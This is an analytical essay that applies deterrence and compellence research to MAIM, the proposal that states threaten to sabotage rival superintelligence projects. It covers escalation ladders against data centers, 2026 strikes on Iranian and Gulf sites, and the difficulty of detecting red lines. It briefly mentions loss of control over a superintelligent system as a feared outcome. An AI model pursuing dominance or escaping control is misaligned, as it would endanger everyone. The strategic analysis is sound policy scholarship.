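| Other factors in the equation | Tit-for-tat (standard error) | Firm-but-flexible (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of last crisis, immediate and short-term balances | 1.56 (0.83) | 1.97 (0.91) |
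| Any earlier crisis, minor against major power, immediate balance | 1.56 (0.77) | 1.38 (0.77) |
| The same, plus the defender's ties to the protégé | 4.41 (2.17) | 3.09 (1.43) |

A coefficient of 1.56 multiplies the odds of success by about 4.8, which would raise an even chance to 83 percent. The estimates in the last row would multiply the odds by about 82 and 22, and they are as hard to believe as the enormous alliance estimate from the same equation. Four of the six estimates are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the other two are close. Fearon adds that Zeev Maoz had found similar results in a different data set.

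In the 24 crises after 1945, the two kinds of behavior differ more in their correlation with success, which is 0.44 for firm-but-flexible diplomacy and only 0.07 for tit-for-tat. These correlations don't control for anything else, but they suggest that the evidence for tit-for-tat comes largely from crises before 1945 or depends on the other variables in the equation.

Signorino and Tarar's model points the other way. In their three imaginary crises, tit-for-tat does more than diplomacy.

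| Probability that deterrence succeeds | Minimal | Low | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Firm-but-flexible only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither helps a defender that is much weaker than the challenger and has little at stake. The published coefficients imply that even both together would not deter an attack in this minimal case. In the low case, however, tit-for-tat changes the predicted outcome from near-certain war to near-certain deterrence.

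That effect is suspiciously large. When the defender is sure to fight, tit-for-tat in this model holds the challenger back as much as raising the local ratio of forces by 1.4, for example from 1:1 to 2.4:1. The proportion between the two sides' preparations seems unlikely to matter that much when the model already accounts for how many troops each side has. The two measures also overlap, since a defender that matches the challenger's deployments usually improves the local balance.

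### Face or information?

Signorino and Tarar follow Huth in thinking that both kinds of behavior work by showing resolve without humiliating the challenger. A challenger who has made a public threat needs a way to drop it. If the defender has only matched his preparations and has offered a compromise, the challenger can tell his supporters that he stood up to the defender and got something in return for backing down.

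The defender's conduct could matter because it can change how much the challenger loses by backing off. In the earlier example, the defender's capitulation was worth 10 to the challenger, war −20, and backing off after a public threat −5, so the challenger attacked if the chance of resistance was below one half. If a face-saving offer removes the loss of 5, the challenger attacks only if that chance is below one third. A challenger that sees a 40 percent chance of resistance would therefore attack without the offer but hold back with it, even though the defender looks no more likely to fight.

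Overwhelming force discourages an attack by making war worse for the challenger, but it also makes retreat more humiliating, which encourages one. If it makes retreat twice as humiliating, at −10, and makes war worse, at −30, the threshold is 20/40, which is still one half. The extra troops would then have gained the defender nothing unless they also persuaded the challenger that the defender was more likely to fight.

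Fearon interprets the same results differently. He treats tit-for-tat and firm-but-flexible behavior as ex post evidence of how much the defender cares. On his account, the behavior works through p, the chance of resistance, and the explanation does not depend on saving face.

The statistics can't show which of the two accounts is right. Signorino and Tarar built the first into their model by letting both variables affect only the challenger's value for the status quo. In such a model, behavior that raises this value has to make success more likely. They also caution that their estimates are better read as associations than as direct causes.

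Huth's scoring is a further obstacle because it gives a 0 to every defender that did not practice tit-for-tat, whether it sent too few troops or too many. This hides how well sending too many worked. It should work at least as well as matching the challenger if the purpose is to show resolve, but worse if the purpose is to spare the challenger's pride.

Suppose that 30 defenders match the challenger's troops and 24 of them succeed. Another 25 send too few troops to match and 10 succeed, while five send more than enough and all succeed. Tit-for-tat would have a success rate of 80 percent, against 50 percent for the other 30 defenders, even though sending more than enough troops worked best. The diplomatic variable has the same problem, because it groups bullies with appeasers.

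### Did the conduct cause the outcome?

A researcher who classifies a defender's diplomacy usually knows how the crisis ended, and can easily call an offer flexible if it worked and weak if it didn't. Historians might describe British diplomacy in 1938 more kindly if the concessions at Munich had led to a lasting peace. Huth's variables describe behavior up to the challenger's decision, but knowing that decision can still influence how a researcher codes the earlier behavior.

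The coding of outcomes adds to the problem. Huth and Russett count substantial concessions as a failure, so a conciliatory defender that gives up the main issue has failed by definition. Some of the advantage of firm-but-flexible diplomacy comes from this rule and would exist even if diplomacy never changed a challenger's mind.

The defender's conduct may also be a result of the challenger's resolve rather than a cause of its decision. A defender can more easily match a challenger's preparations, and negotiate calmly, when the challenger moves slowly because it is unsure of itself. A determined challenger may attack before the defender's troops can arrive. In an invented set of 40 crises, 20 challengers are wavering and will hold back whatever the defender does, while 20 are determined and will attack. Defenders manage to match 15 of the wavering challengers but only 5 of the determined ones.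 Challengers then hold back in 15 of the 20 crises with tit-for-tat and in 5 of the 20 without it, so tit-for-tat appears to work even though it changed no challenger's decision.

Researchers could deal with the first of these problems by giving coders only documents from before the challenger's decision. To deal with the last, they would need cases in which something unrelated to the challenger's determination, such as a storm or a blocked canal, kept the defender from responding in proportion. They would find few such cases among 58 crises.

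### Violence in the opening moves

*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) covers many more crises than Huth and Russett's study, but uses a simpler measure of behavior. It analyzes 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019 and records whether three steps early in each crisis were violent: the challenger's opening act, the defender's response and the challenger's reply. Only 13 of Huth and Russett's 58 crises are from 1964 or later, so most of this evidence is new.

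Beardsley and colleagues describe a dilemma that can be easy to miss in Huth's results. A defender that responds violently may convince the challenger that it is strong and resolute. It may also provoke the challenger, or make it harder for the challenger's leaders to back down in front of their voters and allies. A restrained defender makes its promises of peace more believable but risks looking weak. Trust matters because a challenger has less reason to retreat if it expects the defender to exploit the retreat. Citing work by Mark Crescenzi and others, Beardsley and colleagues note that a reputation for breaking settlements can prevent an agreement that would have benefited both sides.

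Their results suggest that challengers who act without violence run less risk of escalation if they can point to obvious strength and resolve, and that both sides can be more confident of avoiding violence if the opponent's own citizens and allies would object to a disproportionate response. These findings fit the idea that moderate behavior helps by making it easier for the other side to hold back. But they are about avoiding violence, and a defender can avoid violence by surrendering, which Huth would have counted as a failure.

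Beardsley and colleagues also found that opponents were more likely to answer violence with violence, and restraint with restraint, when the stakes were low. They therefore warn against trying to end a low-stakes crisis by escalating it. When a state faced grave damage or a threat to its existence, its response depended less on what the other side had just done. A defender's restraint is therefore less likely to bring restraint in return in high-stakes crises, where it would be most valuable.

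## What kind of threat is a threat against an AI program?

Most of the 58 crises were disputes over territory, and the defender's threat was to fight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of Scale AI, applies deterrence to AI projects. It argues that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to give its owner dominance through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage should keep every state from attempting one. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

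### What MAIM threatens

A state would provoke sabotage by trying to become the only one with *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would fear two outcomes. The state might keep control of the system and use it to locate every nuclear submarine or stop every missile, which would let it dictate terms to the others. Or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.

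They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI developer's internal messages |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run (the long computation in which a model learns), making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data center's cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or the power plants that supply them |
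| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They expect that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, and they want governments to spare data centers that only run ordinary consumer services.

They also claim that MAIM is already the default. They argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get at a buried data center, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. A state that seeks a monopoly must therefore assume that somebody will stop it before it finishes. On this view, no treaty is needed as long as governments recognize the situation they are in.

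This argument is mainly about what states can do. Easy sabotage should raise p, which here is the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will act. But the developer also has to know what would trigger an attack and believe that its rival would accept the consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and they urge governments to spell out the escalation ladder. Until governments do that, MAIM describes a vulnerability more than a working threat.

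Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, analyze a similar scenario and are less sure that it would last. They think it stays stable only while states can monitor one another's projects and easily disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while the most advanced training requires many thousands of chips, but this could change. Security at the projects would also have to keep terrorists out without stopping rival governments from getting in.

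### Who plays which part

The roles from the crisis model fit this situation with some changes.

| In the 58 crises | In a threat against an AI project |
|---|---|
| The challenger | The state developing the AI |
| The attack | The advance toward dominance |
| The defender | The state that threatens sabotage |
| The protégé | Usually nobody |
| The defender fights | The threatening state sabotages the project |
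| No further decision in the model | The developer retaliates or accepts the damage |

A threat against a rival's AI program is direct deterrence, because the state making it is protecting itself and not a protégé. That should make the threat more credible, since a state that believes its own survival is at stake has more reason to act than one defending a protégé.

But the threatening state would also have to use force first. Britain considered fighting for Kuwait in response to an Iraqi invasion. A state that sabotages a data center attacks a country that has attacked nobody, and it has to consider how that country will respond.

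Suppose a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI program. The state would lose 20 if the rival achieved a breakthrough, 2 if it sabotaged the program and the rival did nothing, and 50 if it sabotaged the program and the rival retaliated. If q is the chance of retaliation, the average loss from sabotage is 2 + 48q, which is less than 20 only if q is below 37.5 percent. However vulnerable its data centers are, the rival can therefore deter sabotage, and make the threat of it unbelievable, by convincing the state that retaliation is more likely than that.

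The amount of damage matters as well. In the first section's example, the prize was worth 10 to the challenger and war −20, so attacking was worthwhile if p was below one third. Sabotage that sets a developer back some money and a few months might be worth only −5, in which case going ahead is worthwhile unless p is above two thirds. A government would be most willing to carry out the covert attacks at the bottom of the ladder, but those are also the ones a developer would mind least.

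Two further differences make the old data hard to apply. If both states are developing advanced AI, each is challenger and defender at the same time, whereas Huth and Russett gave each state a single role in a crisis. They also judged that deterrence had failed when there were deaths or large concessions, and an advance in AI can happen without either. Someone would have to decide beforehand which advance crosses the line, and a developer could cross it without anyone outside noticing.

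### "Do not start" and "stop"

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM a form of deterrence, but whether a threat is deterrent depends on what it demands and when. The threat "If you begin training a system of this kind, we will disable it" is deterrent before training starts. Once training is under way, it amounts to a demand to stop, which makes it compellent.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) classes a threat as compellent only if it demands a material change. In 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to send troops across the 38th parallel into North Korea. The American government had already approved the move, so some scholars class the warning as compellent. Sechser doesn't, because the troops hadn't yet crossed. By the same rule, a threat against a training run that a government has approved and paid for is still deterrent until the run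 starts.

AI companies are already training new models, so a demand that a country halt its AI development would be compellent today. A demand that it not go beyond a specified point would be deterrent, at least until it reached that point. Part of MAIM is openly compellent, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections of rival projects. In his data, Sechser classifies demands to admit weapons inspectors as attempts to change a state's policy.

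Scholars have long believed that compellence is harder than deterrence, and Sechser collects their reasons. Giving in may invite more demands. It is also more humiliating than holding back, and people generally dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something new. Schelling argues that when a state threatens to resist an invasion, the invader has the last clear chance to avoid a war. When a state threatens to attack unless another gives something up, it has that last chance itself because it would have to start the fighting, so its target may doubt that it will follow through.

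Schelling's reason applies to MAIM even when the threat is only "do not start". If a developer ignores the warning, nothing violent happens until the threatening state decides to act. Every threat to sabotage an AI project resembles compellence in this respect, so the record of compellent threats is relevant whether the demand is to stop a project or not to start one.

### Compellent threats since 1918

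Sechser assembled 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state explicitly demanded a material change and threatened force if it didn't get one. He left out threats between states already at war, threats to groups other than states, demands that were only implied, and cases in which a state had already seized what it was asking for. He kept possible bluffs, because their insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight. The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41 percent.

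He calls the state making the demand the "challenger", since it is trying to change the status quo. In the table, it is the threatening state.

| Type of threat | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening state spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36% |
| Threatening state spent less | 28 of 47 | 60% |
| Only the threatening state had nuclear weapons | 6 of 33 | 18% |
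| All other threats | 81 of 177 | 46% |
| Threatening state mobilized or held conspicuous maneuvers | 81 of 162 | 50% |
| No such demonstration | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

The results for military strength are the reverse of what Huth found for deterrence. Sechser explains them by reputation. A target that yields to a powerful state may face more demands from it, so the state's power gives the target an extra reason to stand firm.

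A strong state's threat can fail where a weak state's would succeed, even though war with the strong state would be worse, if the target expects the strong state to make more demands later. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the target would lose 10 by conceding and thinks that refusing carries an even chance of war. It would lose 30 in a war with the weak state and 50 in a war with the strong one, so its expected loss from refusing is 15 or 25. It gives in to the weak state, since 10 is less than 15. But if it expects the strong state to return with two more demands of the same size, it would lose 30 in all by conceding, so it refuses and accepts the expected loss of 25.

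The same reasoning could apply to a demand to halt an AI project, because the developer might need the project to resist the next demand. A threatening state could try to reassure the developer by halting its own project too, but then each would need a way to check that the other had halted.

These simple comparisons leave room for other explanations, though. Strong states may ask for more, or selection effects may mean that they mostly face stubborn targets. The result for demonstrations has a similar weakness, because a government that moves troops may simply be more serious than one that doesn't.

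The data also contain few threats between major powers, which make up only 20 of the 242 pairings of threatening state and target, or 8 percent. Most episodes involved demands for territory, including demands that troops withdraw from it. A refusal to give up land is easy to see, unlike a refusal to stop training a model.

### Why 41 percent is not worse than 59 percent

Sechser's 41 percent and Huth and Russett's 59 percent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that compellence is harder than deterrence.

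The biggest difference is in how researchers count a target that does nothing. Huth and Russett count the deterrent threat as a success, whatever the target's reasons, while Sechser counts the compellent threat as a failure. If 100 deterrent threats change nobody's mind, but 40 of the challengers were never going to attack, the recorded success rate will be 40 percent. For 100 compellent threats that change nobody's mind, the rate will be close to zero, since governments rarely hand over territory unprompted.

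Sechser excludes compliance that the threat didn't cause. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but he doesn't count this as a success for the American threat of 1979, because that threat had dissipated by then. He also requires full compliance, so a target that grants half of what the other side demands doesn't count toward the 41 percent. Huth and Russett, by contrast, can count a crisis as a success even if the defender makes a modest concession.

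The same crisis can appear in both data sets under different headings. In the 1938 clash over Changkufeng, Huth and Russett treat Japan as a defender whose deterrent threat failed. Sechser treats Japan as the state making a compellent threat and lists the war among the results of its demands on the Soviet Union.

So the two rates can't show whether compellence is harder, or by how much. Finding out would take a study that applied one definition of success to both kinds of threat and estimated what the targets would have done if they hadn't been threatened.

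### Attacks on nuclear programs

The closest historical parallel to MAIM is the use of threats and force against nuclear programs. In both cases, a state fears what a rival will be able to do later, and the rival hasn't attacked anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment program.

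The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked a nuclear program or seriously considered it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other country before, when it was highly autocratic, or when its foreign policy interests diverged from theirs. The study doesn't measure how often a threat of attack persuaded a government to give up its program, which is what MAIM depends on.

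The most recent case is Iran. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities for twelve days in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's uranium enrichment plants. The two countries went to war with Iran again in late February 2026 and struck nuclear facilities a second time. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

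The condition of the rest of the program is unknown. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, but Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency could not verify the location or state of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Even less is known about the remaining enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels, but nobody has confirmed exactly where, and no inspector has seen it.

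The strikes therefore did great damage to the plants that the attackers knew about, but the outside world also lost most of its knowledge of the program. Iran told the IAEA that inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). This matters for MAIM because a state that threatens sabotage has to be able to see whether its rival has stopped. If a strike drives the project out of sight, the next strike will be harder to aim. In AI, the counterpart of the missing uranium is the trained model, which may survive the destruction of a data center if the developer has kept a copy elsewhere.

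Whether threats against Iran failed depends on which demand one considers. The compellent demand, that Iran give up enrichment, failed, and force followed. The deterrent demand, that Iran not build a bomb, is harder to judge. The IAEA hasn't shown that Iran has diverted nuclear material, but it can't rule it out, and nobody knows what Iran would have built if no one had threatened it. Huth and Russett had the same difficulty with challengers that didn't attack.

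Iran also retaliated, and some of the retaliation fell on data centers.

### Data centers under fire

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. Amazon divides its Emirati operation into three zones so that it can survive the loss of any one. The drones knocked out two, and banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service had outages. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahraini site because Amazon handles American military work there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

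The damage lasted, although Amazon said two days after the attack that its repairs in the Emirates were making progress, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the sites in both countries as still offline. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, though a government at war has reason to exaggerate.

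These attacks support Hendrycks and colleagues on one point, since cheap drones did what they had imagined hypersonic missiles doing. The attacks are weaker evidence that a strike could stop an AI project. AP reported that the disruption stayed local and that Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. A government with spare chips elsewhere could also move a training run, although the largest runs need so many chips in one place that moving one might take a long time.

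Iran has also made threats against AI data centers. On 3 April 2026 a spokesman for its armed forces threatened "complete and utter annihilation" of facilities with American shareholders if the United States hit Iranian power plants. The accompanying video singled out Stargate, a huge AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On 30 November the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, made a similar threat if the United States launched new strikes. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, quotes him as saying "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet".

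These threats have the targets that MAIM calls for but a different purpose. Iran is threatening AI data centers to prevent air strikes, because they are valuable and within its reach. It hasn't demanded that anyone slow AI development. The data centers are also outside the United States, so Iran is threatening one state's territory to influence another.

The Emirates are responding by replacing the single ten-square-mile campus planned near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. The threat made the builders spend more on protection rather than give up the project, which is different from the response MAIM is meant to produce.

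### The United States and China

MAIM is mainly about the United States and China, whose public dealings over AI in late 2026 have been more cooperative than the proposal might suggest. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was to take place by November.

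Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue's aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing methods for testing advanced models. After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xi called for keeping AI under human control.

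The announcements from these meetings contain no threat by either government to attack the other's AI projects. Either government could have made one privately, but a threat that nobody outside the two governments has heard of is hard to reconcile with the common knowledge that MAIM requires.

The United States is trying to slow China's progress through export controls, which raise the cost of advances without a threat of force. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China's response so far has also been economic. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't settle the matter (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

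The incident channel could still matter for MAIM. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, and possibly deliberate attacks that use AI. Sabotage of an AI project isn't among their examples. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of a training run are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps a saboteur avoid detection. A government disappointed by a run might also suspect sabotage when there was none, and it would need a way to ask the other side, which the channel might provide.

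## Which factors would help or hurt threats against a rival's AI development?

A government whose AI project is threatened has to guess whether its rival would really attack, just as Qasim had to guess in July 1961 whether Britain would fight. It also has to judge whether an attack would end the project, because the trained model, the researchers and the remaining chips could survive the destruction of a data center.

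An invented example keeps the two questions apart. The rival, meaning the state that is developing the AI, gains 10 if its project survives and loses 5 if the threatening state strikes. Let p be the chance of a strike and q the chance that a strike ends the project. (In the previous section, q stood for the chance of retaliation.) If stopping is worth zero to the rival, it continues as long as

10(1 − pq) − 5p > 0

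With q at 0.4, even the certainty of a strike doesn't deter the rival, because it still expects 6 from the project and loses only 5 from the strike. With q at 0.8, it stops if p, the probability of a strike, is above about 0.77. For a project worth V instead of 10, the rival stops if p is above V / (Vq + 5). The table shows how likely a strike must be before the rival stops.

| Chance that a strike ends the project (q) | Project worth 10 | Project worth 20 | Project worth 100 |
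|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never stops | Never stops | Never stops |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | Never stops | Never stops |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.95 | Never stops |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The rival stops only because a strike would make it lose 5 on top of the project itself. Without that extra loss, it would continue unless a strike were certain to happen and certain to succeed. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, raised this objection to MAIM. They argued that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having an attacker destroy it, so it may as well continue.

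In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote the objection and reply that a threat is useful even if the rival continues, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research and may choose less alarming methods. This is a good argument that threats can slow a rival down, but not that they can deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue if it expected a firm response, but that is the point in dispute.

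### Stopping a project and keeping it stopped

The closest equivalent of the local military balance is q. Huth thought that strong local forces deterred a challenger by denying it a quick victory, and a state that could reliably end a rival's AI project would similarly deny the rival success.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could do this to a major power, because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. But Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since a single project that depends on a few huge sites may be vulnerable even if the country's AI industry as a whole is not.

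Keeping a project stopped is harder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would mostly cause delays, because developers can start again from an earlier version of a model. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace. MIRI admits that this is a small sample, and players in an exercise don't face the real consequences of a strike.

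Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that algorithms and chips keep improving whatever happens to a particular data center. These improvements reduce the hardware that a given level of AI needs in one place, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently.

A strike can also achieve less when other models are close behind the leading ones. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that models anyone can download were only four months behind the best private ones. A rival that lost its best model but kept enough chips could start again from a downloadable one.

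A small gap also gives other states less reason to strike. Wildeford and Delaney made this point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* in 2025, when they put China about six months behind the United States. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that a short lead in time could become a large lead in capability if progress accelerated. If AI systems did ten years of research in one year, a four-month lead would be worth 40 months of progress at the old speed. Whether the leader would pull away like this is one of the main disagreements behind the debate.

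If one strike only delays a project, the threatening state has to be ready to strike again. Suppose ending the project takes three successful strikes, each with an 80 percent chance of success. All three succeed only 51 percent of the time. The rival would lose 5 in each strike, or 15 in all, which is more than a project worth 10. A long campaign could therefore deter the rival through these losses even if it was unlikely to end the project.

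But the threatening state would also run a risk each time. If each strike carries a 20 percent chance of retaliation, three strikes carry a 49 percent chance of at least one retaliation. In the previous section's example, sabotage was worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below 37.5 percent. Barnett and Scher add that opportunities for sabotage may run out as each side strengthens its defenses.

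Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Delay would then be enough, as long as governments used the time to build that arrangement.

### When a better strike makes conflict more likely

In Signorino and Tarar's model, a weak defender could make war more likely by adding too few troops. The same can happen with strikes on AI projects.

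In the previous section's example, the threatening state lost 20 if the rival achieved a breakthrough, 2 if it carried out sabotage and the rival did nothing, and 50 if the rival retaliated. With a 20 percent chance of retaliation, the threatening state loses 11.6 on average from a strike. The strike prevents a loss of 20 with probability q, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.58. If the rival's project is worth 20, the rival stops only if q is above 0.75, even when it is sure of a strike.

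If q is below 0.58, the threat is empty, as Wildeford and Delaney fear, because a state that doubts its attack would work has little reason to risk one. If q is above 0.75, the threat works as long as the rival is sure the state would carry it out. Between those values, the threatening state is willing to strike but the rival is unwilling to stop, so the state attacks. The exact thresholds depend on invented numbers, but a state that only partly improved its means of attack could end up in this middle range.

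The rival can also lower q by spreading its project over more sites, as the Emirates are doing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter attacks on its AI industry by making it more resilient. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks.) Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the industry.

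Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that hardens its project, ignores warnings and refuses to negotiate has confirmed its hostile intentions. But protection alone is poor evidence of hostility. The Emirates began dispersing their data centers after drone attacks, and a government that wanted only to keep its banks running would do the same.

### Seeing when a rival crosses the line

All 58 crises involve observable threats, so they can't show how well a deterrent threat works when nobody is sure what would trigger it. Qasim announced his claim to Kuwait at a press conference, but a state might make an important advance in AI without telling anyone.

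MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the red line, the point at which the threatening state would act. The rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to see the rival cross it, and both must understand where it is. MIRI considers these MAIM's weakest points. AI models usually improve at many tasks at once, their developers can't reliably predict by how much, and a model can become more capable after training has finished. A rival can also advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

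Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the start of an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They say most forecasts allow months or years between this point and superintelligence, long enough for others to react. MIRI thinks the interval could be too short, and that a line so close to the danger leaves little room for error. The shift from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may also be gradual, which would make it hard to say when the recursion began.

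Even if a threat drew a clear line, it would be hard to tell whether a rival had crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that intelligence agencies may track the wrong things. They can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm might matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Arnold also describes a hypothetical false alarm, in which China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and prepares an attack.

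Such mistakes would weaken the threat, because a rival has less reason to stop if stopping doesn't keep it safe. In the first example, let p and q both be 0.8. Continuing is then worth −0.4, so the rival prefers to stop. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the threatening state would mistakenly strike a rival that had stopped. With a loss of 5 per strike, stopping is worth −1, so the rival does better by continuing.

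Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the example of Russian pilots flying near NATO countries, who can't be certain what would get them shot down. These examples show that a state can leave its response uncertain, but both sides would notice a failed power grid or a jet over the border. An AI advance might be invisible as well as ambiguous, which these examples don't address.

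Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would make advances easier to see. MIRI objects that this is circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without the inspections. It suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Chip factories and large data centers are easier to watch than algorithms. But complying would require a rival to give up more of the ordinary benefits of AI, which makes refusing more attractive.

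### Stakes that both sides know about

MAIM assumes that a state would rather risk war than let a rival dominate it through AI. If so, its threats should be unusually credible. Delaney estimates the probability of three steps, with China as the threatening state. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent, so the full sequence is unlikely even though each step is fairly likely. The estimates are one researcher's judgments.

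By Fearon's argument, when a defender's stakes are well known, the states that still challenge it should be mostly determined ones. A state that began a bid for superintelligence after years of warnings would already have allowed for the risk of a strike, so it would learn little from one more warning.

That argument applies less well to existing AI projects. Companies began most of them for commercial reasons, before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in 2025. No government chose to start one while under an established threat of attack, so there is no reason to think that only the most determined states have projects. Fearon's selection effect would appear later, if governments made the threat widely known and some states went ahead anyway.

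The stakes may not be common knowledge yet. In Mazarr's reading, most reports describe Chinese officials as seeing a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of defeat, and American leaders are confident that they can stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Without that belief, general deterrence is seriously weakened, because a state won't hold back out of fear of a strike it has never considered. In a crisis, though, the lack of prior belief could help the threatening state, because a rival that had not expected resistance would learn more from a clear threat than one that had, and it might reconsider.

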